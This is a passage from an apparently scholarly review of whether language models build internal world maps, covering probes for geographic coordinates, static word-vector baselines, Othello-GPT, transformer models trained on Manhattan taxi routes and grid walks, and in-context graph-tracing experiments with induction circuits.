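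This would put Lille and Marseille on the same spot in central France, although they are more than 800 km apart. The error would hardly show on a world map. The layout of the countries would come entirely from the coordinates the researcher used to fit the probe.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction was. In the largest model, this share averaged 7% when the fitting included the country and 16% when it did not, compared with 50% for random guessing. For New York boroughs in the same model, it rose from 26% to 43%, not far from chance.

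When a country was left out of the training data, the probes tended to put it in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own layout, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They noted that labels for larger areas could produce the same result. If a hidden state marks Norway as Scandinavian, a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark can estimate Norway's location fairly well.

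### The same map from word vectors

The words that occur near a town's name can also indicate where the town is. Suppose that, in every thousand mentions, the name of a town at 60 degrees north occurs near "ski" ten times, and the name of a town on the equator never does. A probe fitted to these two towns would estimate latitude as six times the number of mentions near "ski" per thousand. It would place a new town with seven such mentions at 42 degrees north, about the latitude of Rome, even if no text gave that town's latitude or mentioned it alongside either of the other two.

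Static word embeddings also store geographic information. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found them a strong baseline when it tried to predict coordinates from the small language models of the time. The predictions from those models were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but did not test static embeddings on their own, much larger dataset.

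Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each place by the average of the static vectors for the words in its name, and kept the same type of probe and the same train-test split. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 reported for Llama-2. For years of death, it was 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

Averaging the vectors for the words in a name produces a vector for "Cambridge" that mixes the English city with the one in Massachusetts. Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the other articles it is linked with. The table compares the results for places that have such a vector. In the third column, a score of 1 would mean that the predicted order of places within each country matched the true order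 exactly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
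| Pythia-2.8B hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on R² and close more than half of the gap between GloVe and Llama-2. For years of death, they do about as well as Llama-2. Barenholtz notes that the comparison favours the entity vectors because each name has already been matched to the place it refers to, and because both the vectors and the list of places come from Wikipedia.

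He also looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names at each edge of the map. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as Purdue. Southern places were closer to "dengue". Together, such words give strong clues about which country a place is in, though none of them states a location.

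### How much of Llama-2's advantage is layout?

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2 does better mostly because it is better at identifying the country. A predictor that always answers with the average coordinates of a place's country gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. He also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for that country. This removed all detail within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. A world map can therefore have a high R² while containing very little information about where towns lie within a country, and every representation he tested ordered them poorly.

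This argument seems slightly overstated, judging by his own figures. Pythia matches the entity vectors on R², but its median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so placing a few locations on the wrong continent can keep it low even when the other predictions are much better.

Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a place's country could predict, and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe ordered places within countries considerably better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe was fitted to reduce an error that came almost entirely from differences between countries, so using this information would have helped little. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So most of the within-country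 order he found in Llama-2 is not in the word vectors, or at least not in a form that a linear map can extract.

The R² of 0.80 to 0.86 for places in the United States supports the same conclusion, since identifying the country could not have helped those probes. They could still have relied on which state a place is in. Barenholtz did not run his baseline on the American places, and doing so would be a useful next test.

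A harder test left out a whole continent at a time. Every representation then did worse than guessing the average, with R² for Llama-2 at −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Even a good map could fail this test if it were shaped like a globe. Suppose the model stores the cosine of each place's longitude, which is one of the three coordinates of a point on a globe's equator. A probe fitted to places at 0, 90 and 180 degrees east would learn that longitude = 90 − 90 × cosine. It would then put a place at 90 degrees west, whose cosine is also 0, at 90 degrees east. The globe's second coordinate separates these two places, but the probe would ignore it because it didn't help fit the first three. In Barenholtz's test, the median longitude error for the Americas was about 150 degrees with Llama-2 and 142 with GloVe, which is too similar to distinguish a poor map from a curved one.

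The comparison is cleaner for time. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, R² for years of death was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the word and entity vectors. The language models therefore have a small but real advantage here. Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack world models. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may contain more layout. His baseline also does not address causal or behavioural findings, such as the neuron experiments, or whether a model uses its stored coordinates to answer questions about distance.

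### Why word statistics look like a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word vectors form maps. They start from a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

*M*(*i*, *j*) ≈ log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))].

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their overall frequencies. If Kansas and Nebraska occur together four times as often as they would by chance, *M* is log 4, or about 1.4. If Maine and Arizona occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, *M* is 0. Training a word embedding makes the dot product of two words' vectors roughly equal to *M*, so Kansas and Nebraska end up with similar vectors.

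Now suppose that *M* depends only on the distance between two places. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced items, the vectors then vary in smooth waves across the map, and that the strongest waves are the longest. The geometric memory in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks has similar smooth patterns, but there they come from memorised links. A linear probe can add up waves to recover a position. If *x* is a position between −π and π, then

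*x* = 2 (sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …).

The first few waves give a rough position, and each further one can make it more precise. This may be why a country is much easier to decode than a town.

The theory also predicts that months form a circle and years an open curve, and Karkada and colleagues found both in word vectors and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest patterns in both looked much like the predicted waves. In Gemma, this required excluding the single strongest pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

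The geometry does not depend on sentences that name two of the items together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two different months from their statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and enough other seasonal words follow similar patterns to determine the order. The researchers expect the same to hold for geography, where thousands of words are associated with particular regions.

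In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) offer a related theory that the similarity of two vectors reflects the shortest path between them along a curved surface. If that is right, a model could encode relative distances between places even if no direction in its hidden states corresponds to latitude.

These theories explain where the geometry comes from, but it could still be a map, because anything a model learns about geography from text must come from the statistics of text. The theories do remove one argument for a map, that only a system that had worked out the layout of the world could have such well-ordered vectors.

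Real representations also depart from the simple theory. Wikipedia's many articles about the world wars, for example, make *M* depend on more than the gap between two years and put kinks in the curve. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that deeper layers in several newer models arrange years around a reference year, rather than treating all parts of the timeline alike. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured distances between the representations of 75 countries in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Two countries in the same world region were 72% to 81% as far apart as two in different regions, so geography explains only part of the arrangement. The distances were largely similar across models, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.86.

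### Newer models and finer maps

Some recent studies find maps without fitting a probe to thousands of examples. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts by how closely their vectors aligned with it. This put presidential speeches in roughly the right order, and a similar method recovered geographic order. The method involves so little fitting that the researchers are very unlikely to have introduced the order themselves. But it doesn't rule out Barenholtz's objection, because speeches from the same years share vocabulary.

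Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in open models with around 100 billion parameters. They predicted each object's position from a fit to all the others. The fit was significant in all but one model, with R² as high as 0.65 to 0.85 and median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. They also checked that the sphere was not a by-product of a flat map, which supports the idea that linear probes for longitude can miss a curved layout. But when a star is left out, its neighbours stay in the fit, and stars in the same constellation often share part of their names.

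At the scale of a city, the evidence is much weaker. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the surroundings. Before any extra training, two of the three matched the true descriptions less well than descriptions drawn at random from the same Airbnb listings. Style may explain part of this, since the random descriptions were already written in the style of listings. However, when Chu and colleagues grouped similar hidden states and plotted them on a map of Los Angeles, the groups were scattered almost at random.

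Going from coordinates to a description is the reverse of Gurnee and Tegmark's task, so the models may still know where named neighbourhoods are. *GPSBench* (2026) also starts from coordinates and reports a similar gap between coarse and fine knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time but the right city only 23%, and GPT-5.1 scored 81% and 13%. Naming the city is harder in any case, because there are far more cities than countries.

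Correct answers about direction can also be unreliable. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on the directions and distances between electoral wards in Britain. The models did moderately well on multiple-choice questions, but when given a yes-or-no question and its opposite, they often got at least one wrong. A model that computed directions from coordinates would not give answers that place one ward both east and west of another.

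### What a decoding study now needs

The first requirement is a baseline of static vectors for the same items, including entity vectors for named places. Many studies already run simpler controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, shuffles the labels, projects the hidden states at random and tests surface features of the text. Shuffling shows that a probe isn't succeeding by chance, but a probe that relies on word associations would also pass this test easily. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 63.6%, compared with 10.6% for one with shuffled labels and 54.6% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

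Word counts can be too weak a baseline. Barenholtz also re-examined a study that had separated sentences about pain from matched controls. A keyword baseline ranked a pain sentence above a control 73% of the time, and averaged static word vectors did so 85% to 88% of the time. The language models in that study reached 91% or more, so their lead over the static vectors was much smaller than their lead over the keyword baseline.

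Studies also need to test for layout within regions, because a single R² for the whole world mostly measures whether a model encodes which country a place is in. Researchers should report how well the country label alone predicts location, then fit probes within countries or after removing the label. Reporting errors in kilometres would also help, since R² obscured so much in the comparison with Pythia.

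Finally, researchers should leave whole regions out of the data used to fit the probe. Random splits nearly always leave a place's neighbours in that data, so success on them may not carry over to new regions. When Chu and colleagues trained their models on listings, writing coordinates as text generally worked best for places the models had seen, while a continuous code for location usually worked better in districts they had not. Ideally, the missing region should be surrounded by regions that are in the data, so that the probe does not have to extrapolate. The probe should also account for the Earth being round.

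Barenholtz suggests adding items whose location differs from what the words around them imply. Gibraltar is a good candidate because text about it often uses British terms. A probe that relies on word associations should place it too close to Britain, while one that reads a real spatial layout should place it near the southern tip of Spain.

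## Training experiments: small models in worlds the researchers built

Invented places make it easier to rule out copying. Researchers can go further by inventing a whole world and training a small model only on examples they write. They can then compare any map the model forms with the true one. They can also keep the world the same and change only the examples, to find out which kinds of examples lead the model to form a map.

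### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known of these worlds is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from the list of previous moves, without access to the board or the rules.

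The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The team trained another copy without games that began with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made errors only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games cannot explain its success.

Nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the hidden states with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explain the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose a number in the hidden state is 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on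 that number can identify black discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes that classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead are more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer.

To test whether the model used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the hidden state at the latest move until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored the old board from unedited information. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 positions that cannot arise in legal play, reducing mistakes from 2.59 to 0.06.

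Othello-GPT therefore has a causal world model in the sense that Li and colleagues later defined. It was one of the first clear cases of a transformer that both represents a world it can't see and uses that representation. But the model only has to list legal moves, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could use its representation of the board to plan.

Later work found that the model computes the board using many small rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) describes one in which the model shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. This shift is often right, and later layers have to correct it when it is wrong. Singh and colleagues found that short rules of this kind accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

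They also switched off the neurons whose rules matched a particular pattern of discs. Outside the centre of the board, this cut a move's probability to less than a tenth in 34% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of the cases where a different pattern did. The neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the model can often do the same job.

These rules are compatible with a board representation, because the model partly uses them to compute the board. A commenter on the 2024 report points out that working out the board move by move can take 60 steps, and the model has only eight layers. Running many local checks in parallel may be close to the best it can do. Li and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that a world model that fits only approximately should count as a partial explanation of what a network does.

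### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer could learn a street map of Manhattan from directions alone. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north, north, east. One model was trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, another on the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

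All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection at least 91% of the time. They produced valid routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

However, a model's ability to make legal moves is only weak evidence that it has a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of anything. Two positions may allow the same moves now and differ only in which moves are legal much later, so a good test has to check more than the next move.

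Their first measure, sequence compression, uses pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. One route might go north and then east, and the other east and then north. The same directions can follow both routes, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after each. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checked whether the model gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. If any turn failed, the pair scored zero.

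The second measure, sequence distinction, uses two routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal after the first route but not after the second, and recall is the share of these that the model accepts only after the first. Precision is calculated from the continuations that the model accepts only after the first route, and is the share of them that are legal only after that route.

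The researchers also simulated detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. The destination always remained reachable.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes with 1% detours | With 10% | With 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
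| Shortest routes in traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest-route examples averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn should affect roughly a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one wrong turn was usually enough to make the model fail, as it would be for a system that had memorized routes. The model trained on random walks handled detours far better, but half the time it still treated two routes to the same intersection as if they ended in different places. The same model scored 100% on this measure, called compression, when the test covered only the next turn.

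Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. For the model trained on random walks, the map had many streets that ran in a different direction from their labels or would have needed flyovers across other streets. To test whether a few random mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. However, the program constructed these maps from routes, and nobody has found anything like the distorted map inside the model.

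The distinction scores may slightly understate the ability of the models trained on shortest routes. These models learned to give low probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, and the test counts this as failing to recognise those turns. Their training data also included no drivers who had left the best route, and the detour results show that the models could not handle that situation, whatever the reason.

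The amount of data also differed, from 120 million tokens of shortest routes to 4.7 billion of random walks. But the traffic data contained 1.7 billion tokens, 14 times as many as the plain shortest routes, and the model trained on it was no better. The variety of the routes therefore seems to matter more than their number. Othello-GPT gives a similar result, though the comparison is weaker because there were 20 million random games and only about 140,000 championship games. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and performed badly when the researchers replaced a few of its moves.

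Some of the incoherence came from stopping training too early. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Ordinary training gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid with 75% detours. The model and test routes were not exactly the same as in the earlier work, so the gain is approximate.

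Teoh and colleagues blame the remaining errors on attention. A transformer can attend to every earlier turn, so training does not force it to condense the journey into a current position. They added a second training goal, which required a small network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under detours to 95%. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95% under detours but left compression at 0.64, so a model can get better at recovering from detours without better recognising where it is.

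### Reusing a world model for a new task

Someone who has learned a city can use that knowledge for new purposes, such as estimating distances or choosing where to live. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained models do something similar. The researchers trained a model further on a few examples of a new task that depended only on the state of its world, then looked at how it generalized from them.

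In one experiment, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and it did badly. The formulas that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the models on a small number of examples. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to two games that reached the same board, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. The trained one was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. The trained models tended to give the same answer to different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained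 one type of model to write out the whole board, it often produced a board with some discs wrong but the correct legal moves.

This suggests that Othello-GPT's board is less useful for other purposes than a cognitive map should be. It is compatible with the evidence from editing the board, because a model can use a board to find legal moves and learn a new task from some other feature that is easier to adapt.

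### Random walks against shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues examined the internal workings of models trained on the two kinds of route. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 4-by-4 grids in which every place had a random two-letter name. The names changed with every grid, so a model had to learn each layout from the walk in its prompt. The exploring model was trained on random walks of 120 steps to predict each next direction and place.

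The researchers trained a second model to plan the shortest path between two places after reading a walk that visited all 16 exactly once. They made a third by training this full-coverage model further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of complete tours.

In the exploring model, a linear probe could recover each place's coordinates from the hidden state at its name increasingly well through the layers, with R² rising from 0.15 in the first layer to about 0.93 by layer 8. The directions that encoded the two coordinates were almost exactly perpendicular. In the last two layers, the model instead grouped places by the moves available from them, with corners, edges and central places forming separate clusters. The planning models did not form a clear grid. The full-coverage model represented mirror-image places in the top and bottom rows almost identically.

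The researchers then tested at which layer the exploring model stopped depending on the direction words. Suppose the input describes someone going north from aa to bb, west to cc, south to dd and then east. The moves form a square, so the next place must be aa. If the researchers set the hidden states of the earlier direction words to zero before the first layer, the model has only a list of names, which isn't enough to determine the shape. If they do this at a later layer and the model still answers aa, the other tokens must already contain the necessary information.

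On loops of 4 to 12 steps, the exploring model's accuracy was close to zero when the researchers removed the direction words in early layers. It was 100% when they removed them at layer 8, where the coordinates became clearest. The planning models' accuracy rose only gradually as the words were removed at later layers, and these models continued to rely on the direction words in every layer. Extra training on random walks did not change this.

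The exploring model seems to start with a simple trick, going back the way it came, and move to a map once it has seen enough of the grid. The trick largely explains why its predictions were always legal after two or three steps. Accuracy dropped to 71% after about 11 steps, then rose above 96% after 30, by which point it had almost stopped backtracking.

It also worked on 5-by-5 grids, where 98.3% of its next steps were correct. The full-coverage model was perfect on the task it was trained on but found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge of a larger grid to the opposite edge. These paths need four steps in the same direction, and a 4-by-4 grid has room for only three. The third model found 78% of them while still relying on the direction words, so doing better in a larger grid does not by itself show that a model has a map.

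This is some of the best evidence that exploration favours maps, but the models also differed in what they were trained to predict. The exploring model learned to predict every step of its walk, while the planning models learned to predict only the answer that followed the walk. They might have formed a better map if they had also had to predict the walk. The exploring model never had to plan a path to a goal. Its map helps it to close a loop, which is a real inference, but the experiment does not show that the map would help it to find a route. Baumgartner and colleagues also did not test whether shifting a place's coordinates would make the model name the wrong neighbour.

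### Knowing positions without knowing roads

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught positions and roads separately. They placed 1,024 invented places on a map 100 km square, then first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. These sentences covered 80% of the pairs of places, and the researchers tested the model on the rest.

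The model's distances for the new pairs were off by 0.11% on average. When training covered only 40% of the pairs, the error was 2.63%. There are more than 520,000 pairs but only 2,048 coordinates, so storing positions takes far less memory than storing distances. A nonlinear probe also located places it had not been fitted to, with an average error of 1.2 km. Together, these results are strong evidence for a metric map.

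The model then learned routes on a network with a road every kilometre. Some roads were faster than others, and each training example gave the quickest route as a series of instructions, such as going east on a named road for 3 km. Xia and colleagues held back 200 places and asked the model for routes between them. The table compares three kinds of training. The similarity score is 1 if the route's end lies in the right direction from its start.

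| What the model had learned about the 200 places | Average error at the start of the route | Direction similarity | Exact routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 km | 0.10 | 0% |
| Distances and bearings, but no routes | 5 km | 0.96 | 0% |
| Routes linking them to other places | 0.06 km | 1.00 | 83.63% |

After learning the positions of places, the model was good at choosing which direction to go, but it produced no correct routes. The test required an exact match, so a route that started on the neighbouring road counted as wrong. A correct route also depends on which road each place is on and which roads are fast, and distances between places do not contain that information. When the training included some routes to and from the 200 places, the model could usually produce the correct routes between them.

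The model also handled detours poorly. The researchers took routes it had got right and changed one instruction partway along. When the change sent it down a different road, only 12% of its next choices were roads it could take, and it finished an average of 27 km from the destination. It recovered better at places where the training routes often turned. Probes could read its current position along undisturbed routes with an average error of about 3 km, which is small for a map of this size but too large to distinguish between roads 1 km apart.

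Training a model on routes to a goal doesn't always prevent it from learning positions, which complicates the case for exploration. When Xia and colleagues trained a model only on quickest routes, its map was much rougher, but a probe could still locate places with an average error of 11 km, compared with 39 km before training. Their instructions included distances as well as directions, so even these routes contained a good deal of information about the layout.

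### The same cities, learned through different tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models to calculate different things about the same world, the positions of 5,075 real cities. The training data identified cities only by code numbers and never included their coordinates. One model learned the distances between cities, another the angles between them, and others learned compass directions, the areas and perimeters of shapes, or whether a city lay inside a shape.

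Training on each task produced a different arrangement of the same cities in the model's hidden states. The angle task produced a smooth surface, the distance task long threads, and the compass-direction task separate clusters. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates in most cases, but it missed large differences between the hidden states. Two models can therefore pass the same decoding test and still represent the world quite differently.

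Models that learned two or three tasks arranged the cities much more similarly, even when they had no task in common. On Park's similarity score, where 1 means the same arrangement apart from rotation and scale, they reached about 0.85 in the middle layers. A model trained on all seven tasks formed a world map that was recognisable without a probe. Models could not learn to decide whether two line segments cross when that was their only task, but they learned it easily alongside any other task, perhaps because they learned the cities' positions from the other task.

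Park then added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic to see whether the seven-task model could add them to its map. He trained it further on one task involving the new cities, along with a small number of examples to elicit the other tasks. After training on the angle task, the model could use the new cities in all the other tasks too, but after training on the distance task, it could use them only for distances.

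The distances to three known cities that are not in a line fix a position on a flat map, so distances should in principle have been enough to place the new cities. But when distances were added to another training task, a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when the model trained on that other task alone. A model that learned the new cities from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors.

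Park hypothesizes that training on distances makes the model store the new cities in a part of its hidden state that the other tasks do not use, but the evidence for this is correlational. The experiment shows that a model can have a good map and still fail to add a new place to it. A person who learned how far a new café was from three familiar streets could normally also say which direction it was in.

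### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that next-token training can produce a map and that the map can affect a model's predictions, but not how often this happens in models trained on internet text. That text includes descriptions, directions, stories and tables about the same places, so it is more like Park's mixture of tasks than a dataset of shortest routes. Park's results and the theory of random walks both suggest that such variety should help a model form a map. But real text also contains many ways to predict the next token without a map, which researchers remove from the worlds they invent.

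*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises the possibility that a model with 25 million parameters is too large for such a simple game, and can memorise rules where a smaller model would have to learn something more general. A large language model has many more parameters but also far more to learn, so it may have a greater need for compact descriptions.

Some evidence suggests that the Othello result extends beyond one small network to larger ones, though still in a world with only 64 squares. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models also learned similar features.

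The compression problem also appears in larger models. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. The best of the eight scored 0.53. None of them was a reasoning model like today's, so newer models may be more consistent.

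The taxi models' failures on detours are harder to generalize, because these models, unlike reasoning models, could not write out a search for another route. A large model can also avoid the difficulty of adding new places to a trained map, since, as Park notes, language models can learn about something new from the prompt and build a temporary representation of it.

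## In-context experiments: structure learned from a prompt, and whether it is used

Researchers have given language models long walks through invented grids of words to study the temporary maps the models build from a prompt. The models' hidden states come to resemble the grid, yet the models often get simple questions about it wrong. They do better after seeing the same kind of question answered for other grids.

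### A grid of ordinary words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) devised the main task, which they call graph tracing. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid and wrote down each word they reached. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, reads only this list and has to predict the next word. Its score is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. If the current word is "car", its neighbours are "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it scores 0.8.

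The team looked for the grid inside the model by averaging each word's hidden states over the last 50 positions. They plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). After a long enough walk, the 16 words formed a recognisable grid in the later layers. Rings and honeycombs appeared in the same way.

When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the ordinary order still appeared in the two strongest directions of the model's representations, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. The model nevertheless learned to follow the scrambled order. The researchers compare their results with brain scans of people who saw pictures in an order set by a random walk on a graph. The scans showed a structured representation of that graph in the hippocampal and entorhinal region.

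### Two measures of a map

A plot can flatter the data, so researchers also measure how well the hidden states match the grid. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of linked words:

energy = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖², summed over all linked pairs *i*, *j*.

It is low when neighbours on the grid have similar hidden states. Distance correlation is the correlation, across all pairs of words, between the distance separating their hidden states and the number of steps between them on the grid.

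Suppose four words form a line, A–B–C–D, and each word's hidden state is a single number. The table shows what happens if the model orders the words correctly or swaps B and C.

| | A | B | C | D | Dirichlet energy | Energy as a share of all pairs | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1.0 |
| B and C swapped | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 0.4 |

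The raw energy would also be zero if all four words had the same hidden state, even though identical states contain no map. Dividing by the energy of all pairs, linked or not, prevents a model from scoring well just by shrinking every distance.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict. But the timing alone does not show that learning the structure caused the rise in accuracy.

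### Copying instead of consulting a map

A simpler way to do graph tracing is to copy from earlier in the walk. If "bird" came after "apple" before, a model can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". This always gives a valid answer because every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours.

Transformers have a well-known mechanism for such copying, the induction circuit. Each layer contains several attention heads, which look up earlier tokens independently. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's hidden state, so "bird" is in effect labeled "came after apple". When the walk returns to "apple", induction heads attend to the word with that label, "bird".

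Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, switched off some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads to see which ones mattered. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads reduced it only to about 0.85. The grid in the hidden states remained without the induction heads but disappeared without the previous-token heads.

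Arditi thinks the grid is a by-product of the labels. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so averaging over many visits to a word mixes its hidden state with those of its neighbours. To show that this is enough to produce a grid, he assigned 16 random vectors to the places on a grid and added the average of the neighbouring vectors to each one. One round of this mixing produced a clear grid. He acknowledges that his account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, when previous-token heads work from the start.

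The grid does seem to matter for the prediction, though. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, erased the three directions that held most of it, and accuracy dropped from 89% to 70%. Erasing three random directions had no effect. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads as well reduced accuracy to 20%, barely above the 19% expected by chance. But the model may not be using the grid as a map. If the grid consists of labels for preceding words, erasing it would also disrupt copying.

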